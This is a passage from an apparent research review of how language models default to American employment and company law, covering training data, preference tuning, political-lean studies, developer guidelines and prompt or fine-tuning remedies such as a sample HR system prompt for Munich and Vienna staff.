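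The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with it. Commercial models show a similar difference between languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. When the question was about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75 percent of the time. For other subjects, the figure was about 50 percent.

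A reviewer for *Nature* objected that the training experiment was unrealistic, because it trained a small model on text that was almost all propaganda, while commercial models are trained on very varied text. Waight and colleagues replied that they had always regarded the experiment as suggestive, and that the model went through ordinary post-training afterwards, so the propaganda wasn't the last thing it learned from. The objection limits what can be concluded about the size of the effect in commercial models, but not the finding that changing the text changes how a model describes a country's institutions.

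They expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, phrases it consistently, and uses a language with little training text and few speakers abroad. American employment law meets the first two conditions, since employers repeat the at-will formula without any government telling them to. It doesn't meet the third, because English has the most training text and speakers all over the world. The propaganda results therefore don't automatically apply to American law in English. A direct test would be to continue pretraining one model on English guides to German employment law and another on guides to American employment law, then ask both the same questions without naming a country.

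### Vaccine schedules in 56 languages

In an experiment reported in the supplement to the *Nature* article, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus at what age children should receive a given dose of a vaccine. They asked in the main languages of 59 countries, without naming the country. This topic is closer to labour law than propaganda is, because the right answer is a number that a national authority sets, like a notice period.

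The models' answers matched the American schedule in 65 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model. Some of these matches are coincidental, because 43 percent of countries follow the American schedule. But when the country's own recommendation differed, the models still gave the American age 51 to 69 percent of the time and the local age much less often. GPT-4o gave the local age an estimated 8 percent of the time for a language with 60 percent of its speakers in the country, and about 17 percent for one with 98 percent.

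Asking in a national language gave that country only a little more weight in the mixture. In the jurisdiction audit, by contrast, American models hardly ever described American rules when answering in Chinese. The format may explain some of the difference, since the vaccine prompt required a single number and left no room for a general answer. Many of the languages also have far less training text than Chinese, and the models were older.

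It is also unclear how American these answers were. The American schedule gives some vaccines at two months, but so do other countries' schedules, so a model could give the world's most common age without favouring the United States. Employment rules allow a clearer test because few countries share the American rule on dismissal. A model that states that rule in Korean or Finnish is unlikely to be giving the world's most common rule.

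### Whether a language carries its speakers' institutions

If text from a country affects models' answers in its language, those answers might also reflect how people there experience their institutions. Someone who has dealt with corrupt officials for years, for example, may judge a bribe less harshly than someone who hasn't. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether models' answers differ in this way, using six models and nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, in two preregistered studies. The models rated the acceptability of actions such as paying an official informally to obtain a permit.

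The first study stated the institutional problem explicitly and collected 48,128 ratings, which supported none of its five hypotheses. Ratings of bribery and tax evasion differed between languages no more than ratings of private dilemmas such as deceiving a friend, and the differences didn't reliably follow the countries' scores for corruption, rule of law and press freedom.

For the second study, Powdthavee added versions that left the state of the institutions unclear. The main prediction was that languages would differ more in these versions than in the explicit ones. They did, but not significantly (p = 0.086). They differed significantly more in these versions than in the private dilemmas (p = 0.007). The correlation between moral differences and institutional differences was weak (0.16) and not significant. Excluding Chinese raised it to 0.52 (p = 0.033).

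Powdthavee gives reasons for excluding Chinese, including content moderation, but decided to exclude it after seeing the data and calls the result exploratory. Any of the nine languages could have been dropped, so a single p-value of 0.033 is weak evidence. The comparison between versions is also flawed, because the explicit scenarios and private dilemmas used two styles of translation, while the unclear scenarios used only one. Averaging over two translations smooths out odd wordings, which could make the languages look more alike.

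The paper's explanation is that naming an institutional failure triggers a uniform response learned in alignment training, which hides the differences between languages. The study can't confirm this because it included no models without such training. A simpler possibility is that a prompt stating how the institutions work leaves the model less to infer from the language.

The study also ranks countries by how well their institutions function, which doesn't separate liberal economies from coordinated ones. Denmark and Japan, both coordinated economies, score highly alongside the English-speaking countries. Even a strong result would have shown only that language carries information about corruption, not whether a question in Danish makes a model more likely to assume that unions and employers set wages.

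## How preference tuning changes the default

A newly pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a worker's question about dismissal with more questions of the same kind, as if continuing a forum page. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, usually with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference tuning. Either step could affect whether the chatbot asks which country the worker is in or answers according to American law without asking.

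### How the reweighting works

Before preference tuning, a model already gives every possible answer some probability. Developers use raters' choices to assign each answer a reward, a number that is higher for answers raters tend to prefer. Training then raises the average reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The size of the penalty depends on a number called β. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the result is:

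P_tuned(answer | question) = P_original(answer | question) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation solved for the reward. That form is the starting point of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method.

In an invented example, a model that receives a question about dismissal answers with American rules 60 percent of the time and asks which country the user means 40 percent of the time. Raters prefer direct answers, which get one more unit of reward than asking, and β is 0.5. Tuning therefore multiplies the weight of the direct answer by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. The new weights are 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the chance of a direct answer is 4.43 / 4.83, or about 92 percent. With a β of 2, it would be about 71 percent.

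The raters in this example preferred direct answers, and the model's direct answers used American law. The raters never expressed a view about the law itself. To see what happens to other countries' rules, suppose that 6 of the 60 percentage points were German answers. The table compares three sets of rewards, all with a β of 0.5.

| Answer | Before tuning | Direct answers earn 1 | German answers earn 1, American ones 1.5 | Asking earns 1 |
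|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rules | 54% | 83% | 93% | 15% |
| German rules | 6% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| Asks for the country | 40% | 8% | 3% | 83% |
| Commitment rate | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Default index | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Rewarding directness raises the commitment rate but leaves the default index at 0.80, because American and German answers increase in the same proportion. A user in Hamburg is still worse off, because the chance of receiving American rules rises from 54 to 83 percent. The index changes only if raters prefer one country's rules to another's.

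The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer that had zero probability before stays at zero. An accurate explanation of a German social plan that starts with a probability of 0.1 percent would rise to only about 0.7 percent with one extra unit of reward. Real training only approximates the formula, partly because a model can't learn from the reward for an answer that never comes up in training.

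### Raters, guidelines and examples

These rewards depend first on who the raters are. A rater in Ohio who compares an answer about American dismissal law with one about German law will probably find the American one more relevant, and may not know whether the German one is accurate. That would produce something like the third set of percentages in the table. Recruiting German raters would help only if they rated questions whose answers differ by country.

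The rater may also be a model. Bhatia and colleagues note that developers often build preference datasets from AI-written answers and score them with an existing reward model. If the scoring model treats at-will employment as normal, it can pass this assumption on even though no one chose it. OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, but acknowledges that these do not yet reflect broad perspectives.

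Raters follow written guidelines on what to look for. A guideline that favours directness has the effect shown in the example. One that favours neutrality should produce more comparisons between countries, although a comparison can still present the American rule first and treat the others as exceptions. A guideline that rewards clarifying questions would prevent many wrong guesses, but raters who see only one reply may mark such a question as unhelpful because they never see the better answer that would follow.

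The choice of training examples affects the default too. If most of the employment questions come from Americans, an answer that assumes the user is in America is usually correct, so training does little to teach the model to ask where the user is. The report on spelling found that post-training datasets also contain mostly American forms of English.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering out training examples with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly. One trait it studied was confusion about the date, which resembles a wrong guess about the country because in both cases the model fills in a fact about the user's situation. A model might therefore still assume American law even after a developer removed every training answer that assumed it.

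### Base models and tuned models

Early evidence pointed to post-training as the source of models' political opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The base models, which had only been pretrained, answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback answered more like liberal, wealthier and better-educated people. One of them put more than 99 percent of its probability on approving of President Biden, although Americans were divided about him. A large reward difference or a small β could concentrate the probability this much.

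*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that tuning open models tended to increase their agreement with Americans' survey answers relative to answers from countries such as Jordan and Nigeria. This is closer to the question of national defaults, but none of the comparison countries is a coordinated market economy, and an opinion survey does not show which country's employment law a model would assume.

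Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and found most of them left of centre. The base models scored near the centre, but they often failed to answer coherently, and random answers also score near the centre. The base models' scores therefore don't show that the lean begins in post-training.

Later studies had access to the training data and to versions of a model saved between stages. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* followed the open model OLMo 3 from pretraining through SFT and DPO. The model's positions on eight policy areas leaned the same way at every stage, but less strongly in the base model. Their correlation with the positions in the training data was 0.91 for the last part of pretraining and 0.96 for SFT. With only eight policy areas, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely,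 so these figures don't clearly show that SFT strengthened the link.

The same study counted documents that take sides in the data for the earlier OLMo 2. The table shows the percentage of these documents that support each policy.

| Training data | Expanded welfare state | Liberal economic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, main part | 77 | 24 |
| Pretraining, final part | 65 | 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92 | 29 |
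| Preference tuning | 89 | 23 |

The post-training data are more favourable to the welfare state than the pretraining data, but the two hardly differ on free markets, deregulation and privatisation. Significance tests on the OLMo 3 data gave the same result. If tuning on these data strengthens a preference, it is probably one for public benefits, which Britain and Sweden both provide. Only 152 of the about 193,000 documents in the SFT sample take a clear position on liberal economic policy, so a model has few examples to learn one from.

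Bhatia and colleagues ran controlled experiments instead of comparing finished models. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on different datasets and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. In a 3-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of the increase came in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, barely changed the neutral share and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

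The datasets themselves differed in the same way. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. This suggests a chatbot's habits can pass to models trained on its answers. If GPT-3.5 tended to give American rules when users named no country, a model that imitated its answers could learn to do the same.

Preference tuning on two standard datasets changed the models' positions less, and Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal. That seems to understate the effect on climate change, where support rose by 20 points with one tuning method and 27 with another. But they give a good reason why the effects are usually small. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in length, tone and style, and seldom take different positions.

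To test this explanation, they generated answers for and against each position and labelled one side as preferred. With DPO, the 3-billion-parameter model's support for immigration rose by 53 points when the preferred answers supported it. When the preferred answers opposed it, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because it had rarely given such answers before. The formula predicts this difference. A third method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), hardly changed the model's position in either direction, but a lower β allowed larger changes.

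Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found something similar in much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of refusals, cheating and other safety-related behaviour, these versions scored about the same as the released models, which had also gone through later training. Google DeepMind cautions against applying the result to other model families, and the tests did not cover politics or national law.

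If SFT matters this much, the reweighting formula explains only part of post-training. SFT can train a model to respond with a question about which country a worker lives in, even if the base model almost never did so. Preference tuning can then make that response more or less frequent.

### Models from different regions

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from eight countries. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, using prompts that did not mention politics. Each model then rated how favourable its own descriptions were. The researchers grouped the people by 61 tags, such as support for free markets, nationalisation or European integration, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

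The largest difference between models ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. A second dimension ran from criticism of China to "a multipolar, free-market world order" and accounted for 11.3 percent. Economic views therefore played a part, but they were mixed with foreign policy.

Answers in Arabic were relatively favourable to free-market advocates. Among the Chinese models answering in Chinese, Baidu's was relatively favourable to people associated with centralised planning. Dolan reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that the journal version found Chinese models more likely to favour figures associated with economic control. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small in isolation.

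These differences mainly concern markets versus the state, not liberal versus coordinated institutions. A rating of a politician who nationalised the railways also reflects that person's wars, scandals and views on religion. The only developer in the study from a coordinated economy was the German project behind Teuken, a small model designed to reflect European values. In French and Spanish, Teuken was an outlier near the progressive and free-market ends of the two dimensions. The study didn't test Teuken in German, and one small model can't show how German developers influence economic assumptions.

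Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes. A Chinese developer may choose different pretraining text, write different example answers and instruct raters differently, so a regional difference can't be attributed to any one stage. Differences in how the models rated their own descriptions may also have affected the results.

### Whether harmless and honest models must lean left

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean follows from developers' aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, avoiding harm means discouraging discrimination, harassment and exclusion, which are central concerns of the left. Developers give less weight to values that conservatives stress, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Honesty means following the evidence on matters such as climate change and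 vaccines, where denial is more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that models trained this way "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias", and that researchers who treat it as a defect are arguing against alignment itself.

The argument is fairly persuasive on hate speech and climate science. But its economic evidence is about outcomes, mainly that left-of-centre governments tend to reduce inequality and poverty and that people are healthier in American states with liberal governments. Hagendorff does not provide the further steps needed to get from these outcomes to a choice between liberal and coordinated economic institutions.

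When a manager has to cut thirty jobs, German law protects older and long-serving employees, which shifts some of the harm to younger colleagues. Strong protection may also make firms more cautious about hiring. American law makes dismissal easier but leaves the people who lose their jobs with less support. A model tuned only to avoid harm would need estimates of all these effects before it could favor either system.

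Honesty doesn't settle the matter either. Most economists favour free trade, so a model that follows expert opinion will sometimes give pro-market answers. Most recent research has found that employees' board seats have small effects on wages and company performance, which gives neither side a decisive argument. Honesty does require a model to tell a German user that those seats exist, but that only requires accuracy about German law.

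Hagendorff's argument best supports coordinated institutions on the issue of inequality. If a model treats inequality as a harm, the more equal incomes in economies with coordinated institutions are a reason to favour those economies. But a government can also reduce inequality through taxes and benefits, without sectoral bargaining or works councils, so someone could accept Hagendorff's whole argument and still prefer a liberal market economy with a generous welfare state.

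The claim of inevitability also fits poorly with the evidence on models. Hagendorff cites Rozado's 2024 study to support the view that post-training introduces the lean, but OLMo 3 already had a weaker form of it after pretraining. Buyl and colleagues found that the Anthropic and OpenAI models, when answering in English, were ideologically closer to xAI's Grok than to Google's more progressive Gemini. Anthropic's researchers helped popularise the goal of helpful, harmless and honest models, so that goal evidently leaves developers a good deal of ideological freedom.

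### What developers' guidelines ask for

The best-known public guidelines come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) warns that a model may misunderstand what a user wants. It tells the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". If a user asks about sick pay without naming a country, the answer plainly depends on an assumption of this kind. The model could follow the rule by asking for the country or by stating which one it has assumed. Because the rule says only "as appropriate", the model's training determines which it does.

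The document also allows context, background knowledge and the user's history to override its weakest rules, called guidelines. If a user has mentioned a job in Munich, the model should therefore have good reason to depart from an American default. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the document, so a guideline is only evidence of what the company intends.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to the document on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter for employment questions. A manager who writes, "Since I don't need a reason to fire him, what should the letter contain?" may be right in Texas and wrong in Germany, so the model can't correct the premise until it knows the country.

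OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that versions of ChatGPT adapted to particular countries should respect local laws and reflect local norms. They may change the language or tone of an answer but not the "substance or balance of facts presented". This rule should not stop a chatbot from describing German law to Germans, since different facts apply to them. Its effect on framing is harder to predict, because two accurate answers can differ in balance. An explanation of company boards for German students would naturally begin with employee representatives, while one for American students would mention them later, if at all.

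Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, generally not volunteer its own opinions on hot-button issues. Applying these rules requires judging what is contested, which varies by country. A 2018 US Senate bill to let employees elect 40 percent of large companies' directors was a bold left-wing proposal, while in Germany none of the main parties campaigns to abolish employees' board seats. A chatbot that answered a German apprentice's question about the supervisory board with arguments for and against codetermination would be following the neutrality rule, but with an American idea of what is controversial.

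### How much of the default comes from tuning

No published study appears to have measured which country's labour or company law a model assumes before and after each stage of training. Wang and Suresh's audit covered only finished chatbots, so it can't show whether their American answers came from pretraining text, example answers or raters. Evidence on political opinions suggests that much of a model's leaning comes from pretraining, that SFT can change it quickly, and that preference tuning usually has less effect unless the preferred and rejected answers take clearly different positions.

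Post-training most likely affects assumed institutions by changing the commitment rate. People who write web pages about dismissal rarely ask readers where they live, so a model probably learns to ask mainly from example conversations, and raters' preferences then make it ask more or less often. Post-training would change the default index only if the examples or ratings favoured one country's rules. That could easily happen if most raters are American, but nobody has shown that it does. There is even less evidence on framing.

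OLMo 3 would allow a direct test, because its developers have published the training data and a version of the model from each stage of training. A researcher could put the same employment questions to every version. For the base model, each question would be written as the opening of an advice page for it to continue. If the commitment rate changed between versions while the default index stayed the same, raters' taste for direct answers would explain the change better than a preference for American law. If the index changed as well, the researcher could check which country's rules the example answers and preference pairs favoured.

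## What prompts can correct

A prompt can change which parts of its learned knowledge a model uses, but not what it has learned. A user or developer can name the country, write in that country's language, give the model a nationality, tell it to ask which country is meant, or attach the user's location. These remedies correct different kinds of default. For example, if a manager adds "in Germany" to a question, the model may give German rules but still describe them as unusually strict.

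### Naming the country

In the mixture model of training text, naming the country changes only the weight given to each country. In the invented example, about 70 percent of answers in English stated that employers can generally dismiss people without a reason. If the words "in Germany" raise Germany's weight to 0.98 and leave 0.02 for the United States, that share falls to 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.068, or about 7 percent. Most of that 7 percent comes from mistakes about German law, which naming Germany can't remove.

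Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, measured mistakes of this kind. They took 100 problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice, removed clues to their location, and asked three models from late 2024 to solve each one for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to cite and summarise a legal provision for each answer. Two qualified lawyers then looked up the provisions and marked the errors.

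| City | Any error | Major error | Any error, employment questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 43% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 48% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 41% |

The overall differences are statistically significant, but the American advantage disappears for employment law, where each figure comes from 75 answers and Sydney beat Los Angeles by one. Curran and colleagues suggest that models do better on laws that appear more often in their training data. Australia's main employment statute is federal, and 39 percent of the answers that cited it contained errors. All 32 answers that cited New South Wales's tenancy statute, which applies only in that state, were wrong. The overall gap may also exist because California puts much of its law into a few large codes, which may be easier to cite.

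Naming the city seems to have largely solved the problem of assumed institutions. The statutes the models cited most often for London and Sydney were British and Australian, and only 0.5 percent of all answers cited a law that doesn't exist. The errors were mostly wrong section numbers and wrong summaries. But all three cities studied are in liberal market economies, so the results can't show how accurate the models would be for Munich or Osaka.

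The researchers asked each model every question ten times and found fewer errors when a model kept giving the same answer. Repeating a question may therefore reveal gaps in a model's legal knowledge. It is less useful for finding a national default, since a model that defaults to American law may do so all ten times.

Naming a country in the prompt has less predictable effects on a model's policy leanings. GPT-4o proposed almost the same welfare budget for Spain and Germany, even when the prompt named and described the country.

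### Writing in the country's language

The language of a prompt is a weaker clue to which country's rules apply than the country's name. Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants and international students often write in the language they find most comfortable. A chatbot that relied on language could apply Turkish law to a question from a Turkish-speaking warehouse worker in Cologne.

Prompting in the local language seems to make models slightly better at describing local norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' predictions of how people in different societies judge everyday behaviour with survey answers from those societies. Prompts in the local language reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points. With English prompts, the predictions differed too little between societies, and using local languages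 closed 22 to 69 percent of that gap.

The effect of stating a nationality in a prompt depends on the prompt's language. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), telling models to answer as Americans or Chinese people brought them 18.7 percent closer to those countries' survey results when the prompts were in English, but only 4.9 percent closer in Simplified Chinese. One possible reason is that writing in Chinese had already moved some models' answers towards China's results. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found, on a questionnaire about moral values, that using a country's language or nationality in the prompt worked better when it was also that of the model's developer. None of these experiments covered employment law or company boards.

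### Giving the model a nationality

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this for 107 countries and territories, using ten survey questions that place each country on a map of cultural values. In the 2024 version of the study, cultural prompting reduced the average distance on this map between GPT-4o's answers and a country's real position from 2.42 to 1.57, and it improved the match for 71 percent of countries.

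Naming a nationality in the prompt made the match much worse for some coordinated economies. Without one, GPT-4o was only 0.20 from Finland, its closest match. When it answered as a Finn, the distance rose to 2.43. For Switzerland, it rose from 0.45 to 2.48. The ten questions cover matters such as happiness and respect for authority, not wages or boards. A model's values can therefore resemble those of Finns even if it assumes American dismissal law, and the results provide no evidence that naming a nationality corrects the institutions a model assumes.

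*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a survey with more questions about work, including job security and whether employees may break company rules in the company's interest. It asked eight models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, to answer as people of six nationalities. Overall, this moved seven of the models closer to the real national results. But when answering as French people, all eight gave answers closer to the US results than to the French ones. Summed over six scales, GPT-5's answers were 159 points from the French results and 75 from the US results. Luther and Brown added a constant to each scale to centre it, and different constants would change these distances, so the French result is less certain than the agreement between models suggests.

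A larger experiment isolated the effect of the country's name. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models play respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When given only a respondent's age and gender, one model produced country averages that had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country raised it to 0.52. Further details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve the results. Averaging the real results of neighbouring countries, without any language model, gave a correlation of 0.55 and came much closer to the actual levels.

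Wang also found that the answer format could reverse the ranking of countries. On questions where higher numbers meant less agreement, or less of what the question asked about, adding the country to the prompt made the rankings worse until the prompt also explained both ends of the scale in words. A researcher who has models rate codetermination from 1 to 5 in national roles should also explain both ends of the scale, or Germany and the United States could swap places.

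Giving only a nationality in the prompt can also produce stereotypes. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, simulated answers to social-value questions from six countries, including Germany and the United States. When the prompt gave only the country, the differences between countries were 184 to 461 percent of those between real populations. With detailed personas, whose attributes were drawn from a list that didn't depend on the country, the differences were only 14 to 28 percent of the real ones.

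The exaggeration doesn't necessarily contradict Wang's experiment, in which the country averages were too close together, because the two studies measured different things. If every simulated German answers 6 and every simulated American answers 7, the averages differ by only one point, but the two sets of answers don't overlap at all. Real Germans' and Americans' answers overlap a great deal. Chae and colleagues compared whole sets of answers, so by their measure this example would show a large national difference. Part of the stereotype may be that everyone in a country holds the same opinion.

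Giving a model a national role can also bring in political stereotypes. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini moved 0.19 points to the right on an economic scale when given the role of an American, while models often moved to the left when given the role of a Canadian. Both countries are liberal market economies, so these shifts don't reflect a difference between liberal and coordinated institutions.

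### Survey questions about work and government

Some tests of national roles do cover the economy. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, about income equality, state ownership, the government's responsibility for people's welfare and the benefits of competition. Their ten countries and territories included Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's values. Describing the values of real respondents usually reduced the error further, and adding their nationality then made only a modest difference.

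By analogy, telling an HR assistant that a company has a works council and a sectoral agreement may do more to correct its default than telling it to answer as a German. Testing this would need a separate experiment, because Abels and colleagues don't report results for the economic questions separately, and those questions contrast the market with the state.

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the International Social Survey Programme, whose subjects include work and the role of government. GPT-4o received a real respondent's profile and had to predict that person's answers. It was right 39.9 percent of the time on the role of government, 38.9 percent on work and 36.6 percent on social inequality, compared with 20 to 24 percent for random guesses. These figures are a poor measure of what nationality contributes, because every profile also contained many personal details.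 Always choosing the most common answer in the respondent's country would have been a more useful comparison than random guessing.

### Asking for the country or stating the scope

If a prompt doesn't name the country, the model can ask for it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested how often models ask for clarification, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The ten models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The models usually gave an answer more than 95 percent of the time and asked for clarification on at most about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. But when asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of them recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones.

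The models also called many clear questions ambiguous. An instruction to ask "whenever the question is ambiguous" could therefore produce many needless questions, and it would be safer to name the country as the detail to ask about. Su and Cardie found that adding retrieved documents made clarifying questions even rarer. An HR assistant with an American employee handbook in its prompt might therefore be less likely to ask where an employee works, even if the company also has staff in Germany.

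Newer models err in different directions. In *LHAW* (2026), models carried out long tasks with missing details and could ask a simulated user questions. Of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, 38 percent contained unnecessary questions, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31 percent. The same instruction may therefore work well on one model and irritate the users of another.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much the answer improves the advice, which is the starting point of *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). In a simple case, a model should ask if

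(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the chance that its best guess about the country is right, L is the loss from a wrong guess and c is the cost of the extra message. Suppose the guess is right for 80 percent of users and a message costs 20 cents of a user's time. If wrong advice about a dismissal costs 1,000 euros on average, asking saves 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 euros per user. For a general question about what a pension is, a wrong guess might cost 50 cents. Asking would then save 10 cents, less than the message costs.

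The user also has to be able to answer the question. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied programming tasks, users can answer questions about things they can observe more easily than questions about technical details they wouldn't know. Users can say which country they work in, for example, but often don't know which law governs their contract.

Wang and Suresh recommend that models either ask for the location or state the scope of their answer. Stating the scope, for example by starting with "Under American federal law", requires no extra message from the user, but it helps only if the user reads it and knows that other rules may apply. An instruction to give a single best answer works against both remedies, since it made models commit to one country more often in the audit. Both remedies address assumed institutions but do little about framing or policy lean.

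### Supplying the location automatically

An app can add the user's location to the prompt so the model doesn't have to ask for it. Some apps may already do this. Wang and Suresh note that the services they tested could have contained hidden instructions about location.

The user's location may still point to the wrong country's law. An HR manager in Dublin may ask about an employee in Munich, and a worker may ask about a dismissal while on holiday in Spain. In the European Union, the law of the country where an employee habitually works normally governs the contract, and choosing another country's law doesn't remove that country's mandatory protections. The answer to an employment question therefore depends on where the employee works. The app should treat the device's location as a first guess, and the answer should state it so that the user can correct it.

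### A system prompt for an HR assistant

A company can be more precise because it knows where its employees work. Suppose a software company has 140 employees in Munich and 30 in Vienna, with a works council at each site. Its HR assistant could have this system prompt:

> You answer managers' questions about pay and employment. We have 140 employees in Munich and 30 in Vienna, and both sites have a works council. Use the law of the place where the employee works. If the answer depends on the site and the manager has not named it, ask. Begin each answer by naming the country whose rules you are using. Do not guess a deadline or an amount. If you are unsure, refer the manager to the payroll department.

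The table shows how it could change the answers to three messages. The examples are invented.

| Manager's message | Answer with an American default | Answer with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna has been here three years and her work is poor. Can I let her go this month?" | Probably yes, but keep a record of the reasons | Asks whether Anna works in Munich or Vienna |
| "Jonas broke his leg. Do we keep paying him?" | It depends on the company's sick-leave policy | Asks for the site and his length of service, then gives the period of full pay |
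| "How should we set pay next year?" | Compare market salaries and reward performance | Checks which collective agreements apply and involves the works councils |

The rules for dismissing Anna depend heavily on which site she works at. In Munich, the company normally needs a recognised reason and usually has to warn her about her performance first, and the notice period is one month to the end of a calendar month. In Vienna, it generally needs no reason, but the works council gets a week to comment and the notice period is normally two months. An assistant that knew only that the company was "in a coordinated economy" couldn't tell which rules applied.

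Naming the country in the prompt corrects the assumed institutions, provided the model knows both countries' law, but it may leave the framing unchanged. If the manager replies that Anna works in Munich, the assistant could write, "German dismissal law is rigid, so you will have to get past the works council before you can let her go." The duty to involve the works council is real, but "rigid" implies a more flexible standard elsewhere, and "get past" makes the council sound like an obstacle. The assistant could explain the same duty with "Before you give notice, tell the works council your reasons and consider its response."

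A developer could add, "Explain each country's rules without comparing them to another country's, unless the manager asks." This should reduce explicit comparisons, which the developer could check by counting them before and after. Loaded words are harder to ban, because a manager needs to know when a procedure is slow or expensive. A well-framed example answer might help, although one solved example didn't reliably correct the skew in models' economic predictions. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these instructions on the framing of employment law.

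The system prompt also doesn't specify which course of action to favor. Once the assistant has explained the rules, it might advise the manager to dismiss Anna, offer her training or move her to another team. The company can decide which of these to encourage, but if it doesn't put that in the prompt, the advice will reflect the model's own leanings.

### Whether an easily corrected default matters

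An American default may seem to do little harm if two words can correct it. Every reference work has some default, and a German manager who gets American advice can ask again. This argument is fairly strong for companies, because a developer who writes a system prompt like the one above corrects the assumed institutions for every manager who uses the assistant, including those who would never have noticed a problem.

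Prompting is a weaker remedy for people who use a general chatbot on their own. To add "in Austria", a worker has to know that Austrian law differs from German law on the point in question, which may be what the worker is trying to find out. A recent immigrant or someone in a first job is less likely to know that the rules vary, and may have more to lose from a missed deadline. Bernardelle and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that users tend to treat chatbots' answers as authoritative and rarely look for other views.

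Framing is even harder for users to correct. A German apprentice who reads that employee board members are a peculiarity has no false rule to check, and adding "in Germany" to the question may only produce a longer account of the peculiarity. Developers could measure how much users correct for themselves, at least for assumed institutions, by counting how often people who receive another country's rules reply with the name of their own country and how often they end the conversation after thanking the chatbot.

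## What fine-tuning can correct

Fine-tuning, unlike a prompt, can change what a model has learned, for example by adding German rules missing from its earlier training. It could also teach a model to ask where a user works, or to describe works councils without treating them as odd. Most of the published evidence concerns legal knowledge, and some of it shows that fine-tuning can also change a model in unintended ways.

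### The same facts under three countries' law

The benchmark *CrossLex* contains 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. Its researchers wrote seven sets of facts for each issue, with no clues to the country, and recorded the legal result in China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on the guardian's later approval. Under Californian law, the teenager may be able to cancel it, and under German law, it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase. Because the benchmark covers both California and Germany, its labour questions happen to compare a liberal economy with a coordinated one.

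The sets of facts appear in three tasks:

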